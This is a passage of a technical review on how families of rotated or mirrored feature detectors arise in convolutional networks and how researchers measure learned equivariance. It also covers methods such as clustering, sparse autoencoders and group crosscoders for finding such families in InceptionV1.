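All these theorems assume that the trained function is already equivariant. Augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the training images, is a common way to encourage this. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) studies its effect on ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks trained from different random starts. It proves that with full augmentation, the average of infinitely wide networks over all possible starts is exactly equivariant at every moment of training, even for inputs unlike any training image. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the need for infinite width.

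The finite-width proof compares each network with one that starts from a rotated copy of its weights. Suppose any set of starting weights is as likely as its rotated version, and the training data represent all orientations equally. The network with rotated starting weights goes through a rotated version of the same training. Each network is therefore as likely as its rotated counterpart at every stage, and the asymmetries cancel when the networks' outputs are averaged. The filters must also have a shape that the architecture still allows after rotation. The paper's experiment used an ensemble of 1,000 small networks and handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. On average, the ensemble gave the same label to 3.97 of a digit's four orientations. For CIFAR10 photographs, which none of the networks had seen, the average was 3.89.

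None of this implies that any one network contains a family. For example, each network could have a single curve detector whose orientation depends on its random initialization. The average over all the networks would then respond equally to curves in every orientation, even though no network has a second detector. The average over all initializations is equivariant even before training, when the networks have not learned any features.

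Bökman and Kahl offer an argument that could close this gap, but it rests on a conjecture. If mirrored images are as common as the originals, training is as likely to produce a given network as the same network with all its filters mirrored. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that most networks with the same design and training data become nearly interchangeable once their units are in matching order, so that one can average their weights with little loss of accuracy. If they are right, reordering the units should nearly turn the original network into its mirrored version. Each filter must then resemble its own mirror image or that of another filter in the same layer.

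### Photographs have an upright

This argument applies well to mirror reflection, because a mirrored photograph usually looks as natural as the original and shows the same kind of object. It applies much less well to rotation. Upside-down photographs are rare, so a classifier can fail on them with almost no increase in its training loss. If it does, its output changes under most rotations, and the theorems don't cover its rotated families.

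Small patches of a photograph have a weaker preferred orientation than whole objects do. The rim of a mug or the edge of a leaf can appear at any angle, while a dog's head is usually upright. This fits the pattern in InceptionV1, where rotated sets are common in the early layers and mirrored pairs become more common in the middle ones. But applying the theorem to the early layers alone would be circular, because it would require their combined output to be equivariant, which is what needs explaining. Even small patches aren't perfectly symmetric, since horizons, walls and tree trunks make some orientations more common than others. Exact symmetry under ten equal rotations would space ten curve detectors evenly, but the ones in mixed3b are unevenly spaced.

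InceptionV1 contains orderly families of colour detectors, which a symmetric output can't explain. Turning every colour halfway round the colour wheel would make grass purple and the sky orange, and a classifier presumably uses the usual colours of things to recognize them. Perhaps the families exist because classification requires telling many hues apart, and much the same circuit works for each.

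Symmetric data don't guarantee families either. Bökman and Kahl consider images in which a feature always appears in several orientations at once. A clock's rim contains curves in every orientation, so a network that only had to detect clocks could do so with one curve detector. Rotating any of the images it received would not change its output, even though no unit had a rotated copy. The theorems exclude this case by requiring the equation to hold for every possible input, including a lone arc, but training evaluates a network only on actual images.

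If a symmetry holds exactly, it should also copy a unit's quirks, including every unrelated response of a polysemantic unit. If copies in a trained network shared the main response but differed in minor ones, that would suggest the symmetry is approximate. The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues does not limit how far copies can differ when the output is only nearly equivariant.

### How close trained networks come

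Bökman and Kahl tested their idea by mirroring every filter of a trained network, reordering the mirrored units to match the originals as well as possible, and averaging the two sets of weights. If each filter's mirror image closely matches a filter in the network, averaging changes the weights little and the merged network stays accurate.

The table gives their results for VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR10. The invariance error is the size of the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, divided by the average size of the two outputs. The penalty is an extra term in the training loss for such differences.

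| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Share of accuracy lost by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Mirrored images | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Mirrored images, penalty added later | 90.2% | 0.13 | 1.3% |
| Mirrored images, penalty throughout | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Mirrored images, mirrored copies built in | 89.9% | Almost 0 | 0.1% |

The networks with the smallest invariance errors also lose the least accuracy, as the theorem suggests. Even without mirrored training images, the loss is only 5%, presumably because ordinary photographs show objects facing left about as often as right. On ImageNet, merging a ResNet50 trained on labelled images with its mirrored version reduced accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe. Jordan and colleagues had reported a 20-point drop from merging two separately trained ResNet50s.

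Four ResNet50s trained without labels fit the theory less well. They lost between 8% and 17% of their accuracy, compared with 3.8% and 5.5% for the two trained with labels, even though three of the four had smaller invariance errors. So a network whose output barely changes under reflection doesn't necessarily have closely matched units. Some of the loss may come from the matching method, which sometimes paired the wrong units even in networks with built-in mirrored copies.

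Other measurements score each layer or the whole network. In an early study, *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) examined how transforming an image changes its representation, and at which layers a convolutional network becomes invariant to geometric changes. Bökman and Kahl describe the method as fitting a linear rule for the change in a layer's activations. Such a rule can mix activations freely, so the cosine pair would pass this test as easily as a set of rotated copies, and a good fit is evidence of equivariance but not of families.

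Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the effect of very small transformations on 410 trained image classifiers. If T_t is a rotation by an angle t, they calculate

Lf(x) = d/dt [T_t⁻¹ f(T_t x)] at t = 0,

where T_t⁻¹ undoes the expected effect of the rotation on the output. The result is zero for an equivariant network. They square it, average it over images and divide by the number of outputs. For a classifier's final output there is nothing to undo, so the score measures invariance.

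More accurate classifiers had lower equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant than vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and have much less shift symmetry built in. Model size, the amount of data and the training recipe mattered more than an architectural change meant to improve shift symmetry. Equivariance errors were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on medical images, so the learned symmetries weakened on less familiar data. After further training on rotated digits, a transformer misclassified 1.14% of them, half the error rate of Cohen and Welling's network with built-in orbits. Training can evidently produce good rotation invariance without built-in copies, but an error rate doesn't establish whether the transformer's units form orbits.

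Gruver and colleagues split the error among layers and traced much of it to aliasing, in which detail too fine for a layer's grid shows up as false, coarser detail. Aliasing is one reason rotated copies of a filter on a pixel grid can match only approximately at most angles.

The layer scores for rotation are hard to apply to families. Gruver and colleagues' sample code undoes a rotation by turning each feature map back, without moving activation from one map to another. In a family of curve detectors, activation moves between maps when the image turns, so this method would count the family's regular behaviour as an error. The score for the whole classifier avoids the problem because it depends only on the final output.

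Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) come closer to counting families in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* They distinguish invariant features from equivariant groups of features, and they check their measures on networks with equivariance built in. Bökman and Kahl describe the method as counting the filters in each layer that have transformed copies in the same layer. They also report the study's finding that networks with more of this equivariance often perform better. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) introduces an information-theoretic measure.

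A score for a whole layer can't show which units belong together. Suppose the score is the average match between each filter and its best rotated partner, and a layer of 100 filters scores 0.9. All 100 filters might have slightly inexact partners, or 90 might match perfectly while ten match nothing. If the 90 are circle detectors, each matching itself when rotated, the layer may have no family with more than one member. Merging can also miss poor matches, because a unit that hardly affects accuracy can have a poor partner without raising the loss. However, the reordering used for merging gives every unit a candidate partner, and researchers could test those pairs one at a time with mirrored photographs, much as joint tuning tests curve detectors with rotated ones.

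## Finding families by clustering units

Bökman and Kahl chose a transformation, mirroring, and applied it to a network's filters to find each one's partner. Most automatic methods instead start with a measure of similarity between units, apply it to a whole layer and group the units that score highly. The most common measure, shared activation, works badly for oriented detectors.

### Opposite curves rarely fire together

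Suppose a layer has four curve detectors, A to D, tuned to orientations 90 degrees apart, and one horizontal line detector. The line detector responds weakly to arcs that bulge up or down, because the middle of such an arc is nearly horizontal. The table gives made-up activations for each unit as one arc rotates through a full circle. The last two columns give each unit's correlation with A before and after shifting the unit's row sideways to best match A's. Entries shifted off one end of the row return at the other.

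| Unit | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Correlation with A | After shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detector A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Curve detector B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Curve detector C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Curve detector D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Line detector | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The line detector has the highest plain correlation with A. The other curve detectors correlate negatively with A because each fires only when A doesn't. More data doesn't help much. Adding another 96 patches of blank wall raises the other curve detectors' correlations with A to −0.01 and the line detector's to 0.70.

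Shifting a unit's row is the same as rotating the pictures for that unit before comparing it with A. After the shift, B, C and D match A perfectly, while the line detector matches it no better than before. But the shift only makes sense because the columns are rotated versions of one picture in a known order, and a collection of ordinary photographs has no such order.

The result also depends on how much of a photograph the researcher considers at once. A clock excites all four curve detectors, each at a different part of the rim. If the researcher records only whether a unit fired somewhere in the photograph, the four detectors look alike, but they also look like the detectors for clock hands and numerals.

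One could instead treat silence as the clue. Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, trained networks whose units compete within groups. If unit i receives a total input aᵢ, its activation is

exp(aᵢ) / (1 + Σ exp(aₖ)),

where the sum runs over the group, so one strongly active unit suppresses the rest. In the first layer, the filters within a group tended to become physical variations of one another, such as rotations. However, the team fixed the groups before training. In an ordinary network exclusion is a poor guide, since a curve detector and a dog snout detector seldom fire at the same place either.

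### Shared photographs and shared places

Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, grouped the units of InceptionV1 in two stages, and curve detectors fared very differently in each.

In the first stage, they collected the 200 ImageNet photographs, out of 1.2 million, that contained each unit's highest activations. If Xᵢ is the collection for unit i, the likeness of two units is the Jaccard similarity

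J(i, j) = |Xᵢ ∩ Xⱼ| / |Xᵢ ∪ Xⱼ|,

the number of photographs in both collections divided by the number in either. Two units that share 36 photographs score 36/364, or about 0.1.

Comparing every pair of units would be slow, so the team used a shortcut called hashing. They numbered all the photographs in a random order and noted the lowest number in each unit's collection. The chance that two units have the same lowest number is exactly J. The team used 6,000 such orders, split into 2,000 batches of three, and grouped two units if all three numbers agreed in at least one batch. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − J³)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86% for the two units above, so the first stage groups even many pairs with a low J.

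The first stage can group units that detect cars with units that detect roads, because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The second stage is meant to separate them. For up to 100 photographs per group, the team marked the positions where each unit's activation map was above zero, then calculated the Jaccard similarity between units' marked positions. The settings are much stricter than in the first stage. On a given photograph, two units have a roughly even chance of matching if their similarity is 0.8 and almost no chance if it is 0.5, although a match on one photograph is enough.

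Park and colleagues report that the first stage kept curve detectors together, but the second split them up because detectors for different orientations are active at different positions. This is the clearest evidence that clustering by activation breaks up families. It also suggests that adjusting the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Opposite curves, like cars and roads, appear in the same photographs but at different positions, so a threshold loose enough to keep the curve detectors together would probably also group road detectors with car detectors again.

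The method works better on units that detect the faces of different dog breeds, which it groups together. A unit that prefers one breed presumably responds somewhat to others, so its map overlaps with theirs. Shared activation can therefore recover a family if each member's tuning is broad compared with the differences between members. Among curve detectors, only neighbours in orientation overlap. A chain of neighbours might still link most of the set, but the wide gaps in mixed3b would break it.

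To test whether people could make sense of the groups, the team ran an experiment with 244 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Each task showed example patches for six units, usually five from one group and an intruder from elsewhere in the network, and asked workers to pick the units that belonged together. They wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time for NeuroCartography's groups, compared with 6.1% for hand-picked groups and 30.6% for random sets. When the units were ranked by the share of workers who included them, a true member outranked an intruder with probability 0.91 (0.97 for the hand-picked groups). The workers also described the groups in similar words.

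This is good evidence that the groups are coherent, but the design can't show whether a group is missing members. A group with only two of the ten curve detectors would still look coherent, and a randomly chosen intruder would almost never be one of the other eight.

NeuroCartography mostly finds units that detect the same concept in the same place, including near-duplicates. The hashing settings determine the number of groups, and the team chose some of those settings because the resulting example patches looked coherent.

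The team did find more curve detectors with a different method. They selected a group in mixed3b that detects one curve, set its activation maps to 1 everywhere and propagated the signal forward through the network. Curve detectors in later layers were among the units that responded. This method relies on the weights instead of shared activation, but it follows a concept from layer to layer and doesn't sort the units within a layer.

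### Groups that serve one class

Unlike NeuroCartography, *NeurFlow* can place a unit in several groups, for example when the unit detects both cats and cars. It also considers far fewer units, working backwards from the output for a single class, such as "bee".

For each target unit, the method collects the 50 image patches that excite it most. It then looks in the previous layer for what the paper calls core concept neurons: the set of units, up to a fixed number (usually 16), whose removal would replace the most of those 50 patches. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so the method raises each earlier unit's activation from zero to its actual value in 50 small steps, adds up the estimated effect on the target, and keeps the 16 units with the largest totals. These units become the next targets.

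The grouping takes three steps:

1. Describe each patch by a list of the average activations of the units in a layer, and cluster the patches by these lists. A silhouette score, which compares a patch's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, decides how many clusters each unit's patches form.
2. Average the lists within each cluster.
3. Cluster the averages, and put two units in the same group if any of their patch clusters end up together.

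Comparing these lists works poorly for rotated copies. In the table above, an arc at 0 degrees gives the list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), and at 180 degrees it gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.5). The second list is the first with two entries swapped, but the ordinary distance between them is √2, as if the patches had little in common. For small patches, the method would therefore probably put A and C in different groups. When the target is a circle detector, the curve detectors that feed it could all be among its core units, but the last step would probably separate them.

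The experiments on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (the original name of InceptionV1) mainly test whether the core units matter. Removing them changed a target's preferred patches more, on average, than removing random sets of the same size. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, masking the core units reduced accuracy to almost zero, while masking random units had little effect.

In another experiment, the method found separate groups of units for pink petals, green backgrounds and bees in ResNet50, which sometimes mistakes flowers for bees. Masking a group lowered the "bee" score most on images that contained the corresponding feature. This supports the team's labels, but it doesn't establish that the petal group contains every unit that detects petals. The method finds units that serve one concept within one class, so it can't be expected to list a whole family.

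### Finding the property that varies

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, looked for properties such as angle or frequency that account for much of the variation in a layer. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the units in a layer at one random position per photograph. They then fitted a small number of axes to these activations, without sorting the units into groups. They generated images whose activations roughly matched points along each axis, and judged by eye how the images changed from one end to the other.

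They first tried this on 28 artificial Gabor filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase (which side of an edge is dark). Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which the data vary as independently as possible, recovered all three properties. Principal component analysis (PCA), which requires the axes to be perpendicular, missed angle, and two other methods recovered none of the three.

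Based on the hand-made taxonomy, the team expected to find seven properties in the first two layers of InceptionV1: the same three for Gabor filters, and four kinds of colour contrast. With 16 axes, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second.

The agreement is encouraging because the method used no information about the hand-made families. But the judges knew what they were looking for, and could look for the seven changes in 16 series of images. Dey and colleagues acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias and note that no numerical test of such an axis exists. A more convincing test would have mixed these images with images from random axes and shown them to people who didn't know the expected answers.

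A straight axis also suits a property like frequency, which runs from low to high, better than one like orientation, which returns to its starting point. On an axis that measures A's activation minus C's, the value goes from 1 to 0 to −1 and back to 0 as the arc turns, so the curves that B and D detect both get the value 0. Telling all the orientations apart takes at least two axes, which the method would count as separate dimensions. The method could recover the property that a family varies in, at least in pieces, but a researcher would still have to choose the number of axes and decide which units belong to the family.

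### Filters of the same shape

A filter's weights, unlike its activations, don't depend on which images one uses. In most networks the weights are hard to compare, because each filter has a separate grid of them for every unit in the previous layer. Some newer networks use depthwise convolution, in which each filter slides over only one map from the previous layer and a separate step mixes the maps. Each filter is then a single small grid, so one can compare the patterns of weights directly.

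Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, grouped more than a million 7 × 7 filters from several networks by their patterns. They first removed differences in average weight and overall strength, then trained a small network to compress each filter to a single number between 0 and 1 and reconstruct the filter from it. Reconstructing filters from 500 evenly spaced numbers produced a strip of gradually changing patterns, which the team divided by eye into labelled stretches. The patterns included blobs with a contrasting surround, crosses, and edges.

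The team counted a filter as classified if it was close enough to some shape on the strip. Over 97% of the filters in a small ConvNeXtV2 network met this test, but only 57% in ConvMixer did. The paper mentions eight main classes in one place and ten core patterns in another, which suggests how much the number depends on where people set the boundaries between classes.

These classes also separate rotated copies of the same pattern. Filters with a vertical edge form one class and filters with a horizontal edge form another, though a quarter turn would change one pattern into the other. Rotating each filter before the comparison would easily fix that.

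The larger problem is that a filter's shape doesn't determine what its unit detects. The same edge-shaped filter might find the boundary of a furry region in a map of fur and of a red region in a map of red. Members of a class come from all depths of the network, and most probably share only a geometrical operation.

They behave like duplicates, at least for that operation. In *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (2024), the same team replaced thousands of filters in ConvNeXtV2 with rescaled versions of a few, and accuracy fell only a little. It also fell only a little when the team gave a network just eight different depthwise filters and kept them fixed. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaced the learned filters with idealized ones, based on Gaussian blobs and their derivatives, and got results that were almost as good. This kind of replacement shouldn't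 work for an ordinary family, because a network that used one curve detector in place of all ten would lose information about which way a curve faces.

### Comparing neurons after alignment

Neuroscientists who want to sort visual neurons into types have the same problem with orientation. The retina has several dozen types of ganglion cell, each of which forms a feature map much like a convolutional one. It is unclear whether the visual cortex has comparable types. Neurons in V1, its first stage, respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, so comparing their raw responses would tend to sort them by angle and position instead of by what they compute.

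One solution is to build rotation into a model of the neurons. The network in *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (Ecker et al., 2018) calculates each feature at several orientations and predicts a neuron's response as a weighted sum of the results. Two neurons that compute the same thing at different angles can then have the same weights, shifted along the list of orientations. Ecker and colleagues obtained 16 groups of neurons with similar spatial patterns regardless of preferred orientation. In *Rotation-Invariant Clustering of Neuronal Responses in Primary Visual Cortex* (2020), Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues developed a clustering method for such a model and applied it to 6,000 neurons in mice. In effect, these methods shift the rows of the table at the start of this section before comparing them, but the rows contain weights instead of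 activations.

They can therefore group rotated copies. But Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* that different combinations of features can produce the same response, so two equivalent neurons may have quite different weights. The 2020 method also doesn't account for neurons that respond to the same pattern at different sizes.

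Bashiri's team compared the neurons' predicted responses instead, in two steps. First, they took one neuron as the template and trained a small network to generate a loop of images for it. The images all excite the neuron about as strongly as possible but otherwise differ as much as they can. For a simple cell, which responds to stripes in an exact position, the images are all alike. For a complex cell, which responds about equally wherever the light and dark stripes fall, the stripes drift from one image to the next around the loop.

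Second, they fitted this loop to another neuron, the target. They looked for the combination of shifting, rotating, resizing and slanting that made the images excite the target most. If gᵢ(z) is the image at point z on neuron i's loop, the likeness is

s(i, j) = max over T of the average over z of rⱼ(T gᵢ(z)),

where T is a transformation and rⱼ is neuron j's response on a scale from 0 for a grey image to 1 for its best image. The same transformation has to work for the whole loop. Doing this for every pair gives a table of scores, and the team grouped neurons whose rows in it were similar.

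They first tested the method on 36 simulated neurons of six types, with members of a type differing in position, angle, size and slant. It recovered all six types. They then applied it to a model of V1 neurons from two macaques, using the 100 neurons that the model predicted best. They found two large groups, corresponding to simple and complex cells, and three smaller ones, including neurons that respond to checkerboard-like textures. All five groups contained neurons from both animals. The team can't rule out that some groups come from how the data were recorded or processed.

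Of these measures, s(i, j) comes closest to the orbit definition. If one unit is an exact rotated copy of another, some rotation makes the score 1 in both directions. Inexact copies score slightly less, so the score measures how inexact they are. Gaps between the members' orientations don't matter, because T can rotate by any angle. The best T for each member also gives its orientation. The method needs only a way to predict a unit's response to any image, so one could apply it directly to the units of InceptionV1.

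It should also help with units that merely use curves. A picture of a circle contains an arc in the right place for a curve detector, so images that excite a circle detector might also excite a curve detector fairly well. But a lone arc would excite the circle detector much less. The scores would be high in one direction only, as they are for simple and complex cells, so requiring high scores in both directions would keep the two detectors apart.

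The families found still depend on which transformations are allowed. The version used on the macaque neurons allows resizing and slanting, which can turn a circle into an ellipse, so it would treat detectors of the two shapes as copies. For curve detectors, a researcher might allow only rotations and shifts. The method also takes a lot of computation, because a layer of 500 units would need 250,000 comparisons. If the search settles on a poor alignment, it could also split a real family.

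The number of groups is still partly a choice. Bashiri's team cut the tree of similarities at the point that gave the fewest groups whose members still looked alike. Repeating the analysis from different random starts gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.75, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, report that previous groupings of mouse V1 neurons had no clear boundaries and often changed from one run to the next. They added a term to their model's training objective that pulls each neuron's weights towards one of a preset number of centres. The groupings became more consistent, and the model's predictions stayed about as accurate. This would be expected if distinct types exist, but it could also happen if the neurons vary continuously and the model is flexible enough to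 describe them in clumps, so it doesn't settle whether the types are real.

Curve detectors, for example, vary continuously in orientation, so a method that looks for dense clusters of similar units can find the family only after alignment has removed the differences in orientation. Even with perfect alignment, the method compares only individual units, so it would miss any curve detector that a layer represents as a direction across several units.

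## Families of directions: sparse autoencoders and group crosscoders

Because of superposition, an orientation that seems to be missing from the curve family may be represented by a direction rather than a single neuron. For example, a layer might represent a curve facing lower left by slightly activating three units, each of which also helps to detect something else. The right weighted combination of the three detects the curve, even though none of them looks like a curve detector on its own.

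Before researchers can ask which directions form a family, they have to choose a limited set of candidates. This is difficult because even a layer with 480 units, such as mixed3b of InceptionV1, has infinitely many directions, and most of them mix unrelated features.

### Learning a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It applies the idea of sparse coding to activations instead of pixels. Let x be the list of activations at one position in an image. The encoder calculates a strength for every direction in the dictionary,

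z(x) = ReLU(W x + c),

where W is a matrix of learned weights and c a list of constants. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the i-th direction and b is another list of constants. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ zᵢ(x) |dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to how much of each direction the decoder uses, with its strength set by λ. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of directions for every position, and there would be little reason for any one of them to mean something by itself.

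The penalty can also produce new curve detectors. Suppose a curve halfway between the preferred orientations of two neighbouring units gives each an activation of 2. Rebuilding (2, 2) from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) incurs a penalty of (2 + 2)λ = 4λ, while using the single direction (0.71, 0.71) reduces it to 2.83λ. If such curves are common, the penalty favours adding this direction to the autoencoder's dictionary, where it will look like a detector for the orientation in between. This can happen even if no later layer treats that combination as a separate feature.

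### Filling the gaps between curve detectors

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. Gorton sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, choosing positions in proportion to the size of their activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. Each autoencoder trained on five billion activation lists. For mixed3b, the autoencoder covered only the branch with 5 × 5 filters, where most curve detectors are, and its dictionary had eight times as many directions as the branch has units.

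Gorton then tested the directions on drawn curves of different orientations and radii, as Cammarata's team had tested the units. Some directions closely matched the known curve units, which is a check on the method. Others filled several of the gaps by responding most strongly to orientations that no unit preferred. Their responses to the drawn curves were many standard deviations above average, like those of the original units. But the paper shows only a selection of the new detectors and doesn't measure how evenly the whole set covers the circle.

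The autoencoders also split up units that had been hard to classify. Unit 44 of conv2d1, which is unsorted in the hand-made taxonomy, contributes to detectors of brightness gradients in various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries with fur on one side. The autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and a furry boundary detector with the same orientation.

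Unit 359 of mixed3b, a double curve detector, is the most interesting case for the definition of a family. The autoencoder split it mainly into two single-curve directions and a third direction that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the third direction was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more with larger values of λ. As λ rose, the maximum activation of the double curve direction fell and those of the two single-curve directions grew. If this interpretation is right, the two single-curve directions belong to the family and the unit is where they overlap, so there is no need to decide whether the unit itself belongs. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three autoencoders and one unit.

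Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents its results as examples. A later experiment with all the branches of mixed3b showed that many features are spread across them. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The new curve detectors remain valid, but an autoencoder trained on one branch can miss others.

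Later work supports the main finding. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, also report that sparse autoencoder directions fill most of the gaps between the curve units, but they regard these directions as slices of one continuous feature. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied layers mixed4a to mixed4e with autoencoders that replace the penalty with a fixed limit of 32 active directions. The dictionaries for mixed4b and mixed4c included directions for left-facing and right-facing animals. In one circuit, a left-facing and a right-facing direction in mixed4b both fed a direction for animal faces in mixed4c. The network combines mirrored dog-head units in a similar way, but the paper gives only a few such examples.

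The number of curve detectors in a dictionary depends on the dictionary's size, on λ, and possibly on chance, so it isn't a fixed property of the network. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, note that otherwise identical sparse autoencoders can learn significantly different dictionaries from different random starts. A second dictionary for mixed3b might therefore divide the circle of orientations at different points.

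### Why an ordinary dictionary doesn't reveal families

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of directions but does not sort them into families. Grouping directions that tend to be active on the same images has much the same weakness as grouping units that way. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested such methods on artificial activations built from 128 known features. Half of the features were curved, and a dictionary needs several directions to cover each curved feature.

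On average, the best single direction reproduced 36% of the variance in a feature's contribution. Grouping the directions by their activation statistics raised this to 60% with one method and 65% with another. When some features tended to occur together, as cars and roads do, the first method's figure fell to 41% and the second's to 59%.

Comparing the directions themselves doesn't help either. The directions for an upward curve and a downward curve may be perpendicular, in which case we can't tell from their numbers that rotating the image connects them. The autoencoder lacks the information needed to connect them, because it processes each list of activations without data on how the layer's activations change when the image turns.

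### The layer's response to 32 versions of an image

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, supplies that information during training. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several lists of activations from a single list of feature strengths. Researchers had used crosscoders to match features across layers or between models. In a group crosscoder, the lists are one layer's activations for transformed versions of the same image.

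The transformations are 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a mirror reflection. These 32 transformations form a dihedral group. Gorton ran all 32 versions of each ImageNet photograph through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations in mixed3b. The method then turns each grid of activations back upright, so that the same coordinates always match the same point in the scene. This changes only the positions of the activations, so if an upward-facing curve was rotated to face left, the activations at that point still represent a left-facing curve. Gorton took ten points from each photograph, favouring those with large activations, and kept them inside a circle to avoid edge effects.

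If a(gI) is the list of activations at the chosen point after transformation g, the crosscoder has the input

x₀ = a(I)

and the target

x = [a(gI) for all 32 transformations g].

Since mixed3b has 480 units, the input has 480 numbers and the target has 32 × 480 = 15,360. Let fᵢ be the i-th vector in the crosscoder's dictionary. The strengths and the prediction are

z(x₀) = ReLU(W x₀ + c)
x̂ = b + Σ zᵢ(x₀) fᵢ,

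and training minimizes the average over the data of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ zᵢ(x₀) |fᵢ|.

The formulas are almost the same as for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but each dictionary vector consists of 32 blocks of 480 numbers. The first block describes the layer's activations when the feature is present in the original image. Each of the others describes what the activations typically become after one transformation of the image. For an upward curve, the block for a 90-degree rotation should contain the layer's direction for a left-facing curve.

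The encoder receives only the untransformed activations, so the crosscoder can't learn features for rotated copies that the network lacks. If mixed3b detected upward curves but not left-facing ones, the encoder would have no activations from which to detect a left-facing curve, and the dictionary would contain no feature for it. This design also let Gorton visualize each feature with the ordinary method instead of generating 32 images at once.

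### Shifting the blocks

If we use only the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, the dictionary vectors for members of a family contain the same blocks in shifted order. Let a, b, c and d be the layer's directions for curves facing up, left, down and right, and suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. Rotating an upward-facing curve step by step produces a, b, c and d in turn, so its dictionary vector is [a, b, c, d]. Starting from a left-facing curve gives [b, c, d, a].

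Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their entries divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For these two vectors, the sum is

a·b + b·c + c·d + d·a = 0,

which suggests that the features have nothing in common. But moving the last block of [b, c, d, a] to the front gives [a, b, c, d], and the similarity becomes 1. The shift corresponds to starting from the same curve in a different orientation.

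In general, each transformation g reorders the blocks of a dictionary vector without changing the numbers inside them. Gorton compares two features by trying all 32 reorderings and keeping the highest similarity:

S_ij = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g fⱼ).

Rotated detectors are hard to compare using ordinary photographs, which come in no particular order. This approach solves that problem because the 32 blocks have a known order. Once the crosscoder is trained, each comparison takes only a little arithmetic, much less than searching for the best way to align generated images, as Bashiri's team did for neurons.

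The score S_ij only partly settles whether double curve detectors belong to the family. Suppose a feature responds equally to upward and downward curves. Its dictionary vector points along [a + c, b + d, c + a, d + b], and its best possible similarity to [a, b, c, d] is 0.71. A plain orbit definition would exclude this feature from the family, while S_ij treats it as closely related. Someone would still have to choose the minimum score for membership.

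The paper stores the 16 rotated versions first and their mirror images after them. Its rule for a reflection is to swap these two halves and then reverse the order of the new second half, except for its first block. This can't be right as written, because reflecting an image twice restores it, but applying the rule twice leaves both halves in reverse order. With the blocks in the paper's order, both halves should be reversed after the swap.

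The mistake may be only in the text. If it is also in the code, comparisons between rotated features are unaffected, but some comparisons between mirrored features are wrong. The mistake would then matter little for curve detectors but could matter more for S-curve detectors, which form a single family only if reflections are counted as variants.

### Clusters and symmetries in mixed3b

To look for families, Gorton plotted the features with UMAP, a method that reduces data to fewer dimensions while trying to keep similar items close together. Gorton first used UMAP with S_ij to place the features in four dimensions, then applied it again to reduce the four to two. The resulting map had distinct clusters that largely matched the families in the 2020 taxonomy.

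One cluster contained both corners and divots (sharp curves sticking out), arranged in a gradual series from angular to curved shapes. No rotation turns a corner into a divot, so the orbit definition would put them in separate families. The clusters are therefore looser than orbits. This looser grouping fits the glossary's phrase "small variations of the same thing", but it again makes it hard to decide where a family ends, since small steps lead from a sharp angle to a smooth arc.

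For comparison, Gorton made a similar map from an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the whole of mixed3b. This map had some structure within families, including the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were much less clear. The comparison gives the group crosscoder an advantage, because the autoencoder's map used cosine similarity without alignment.

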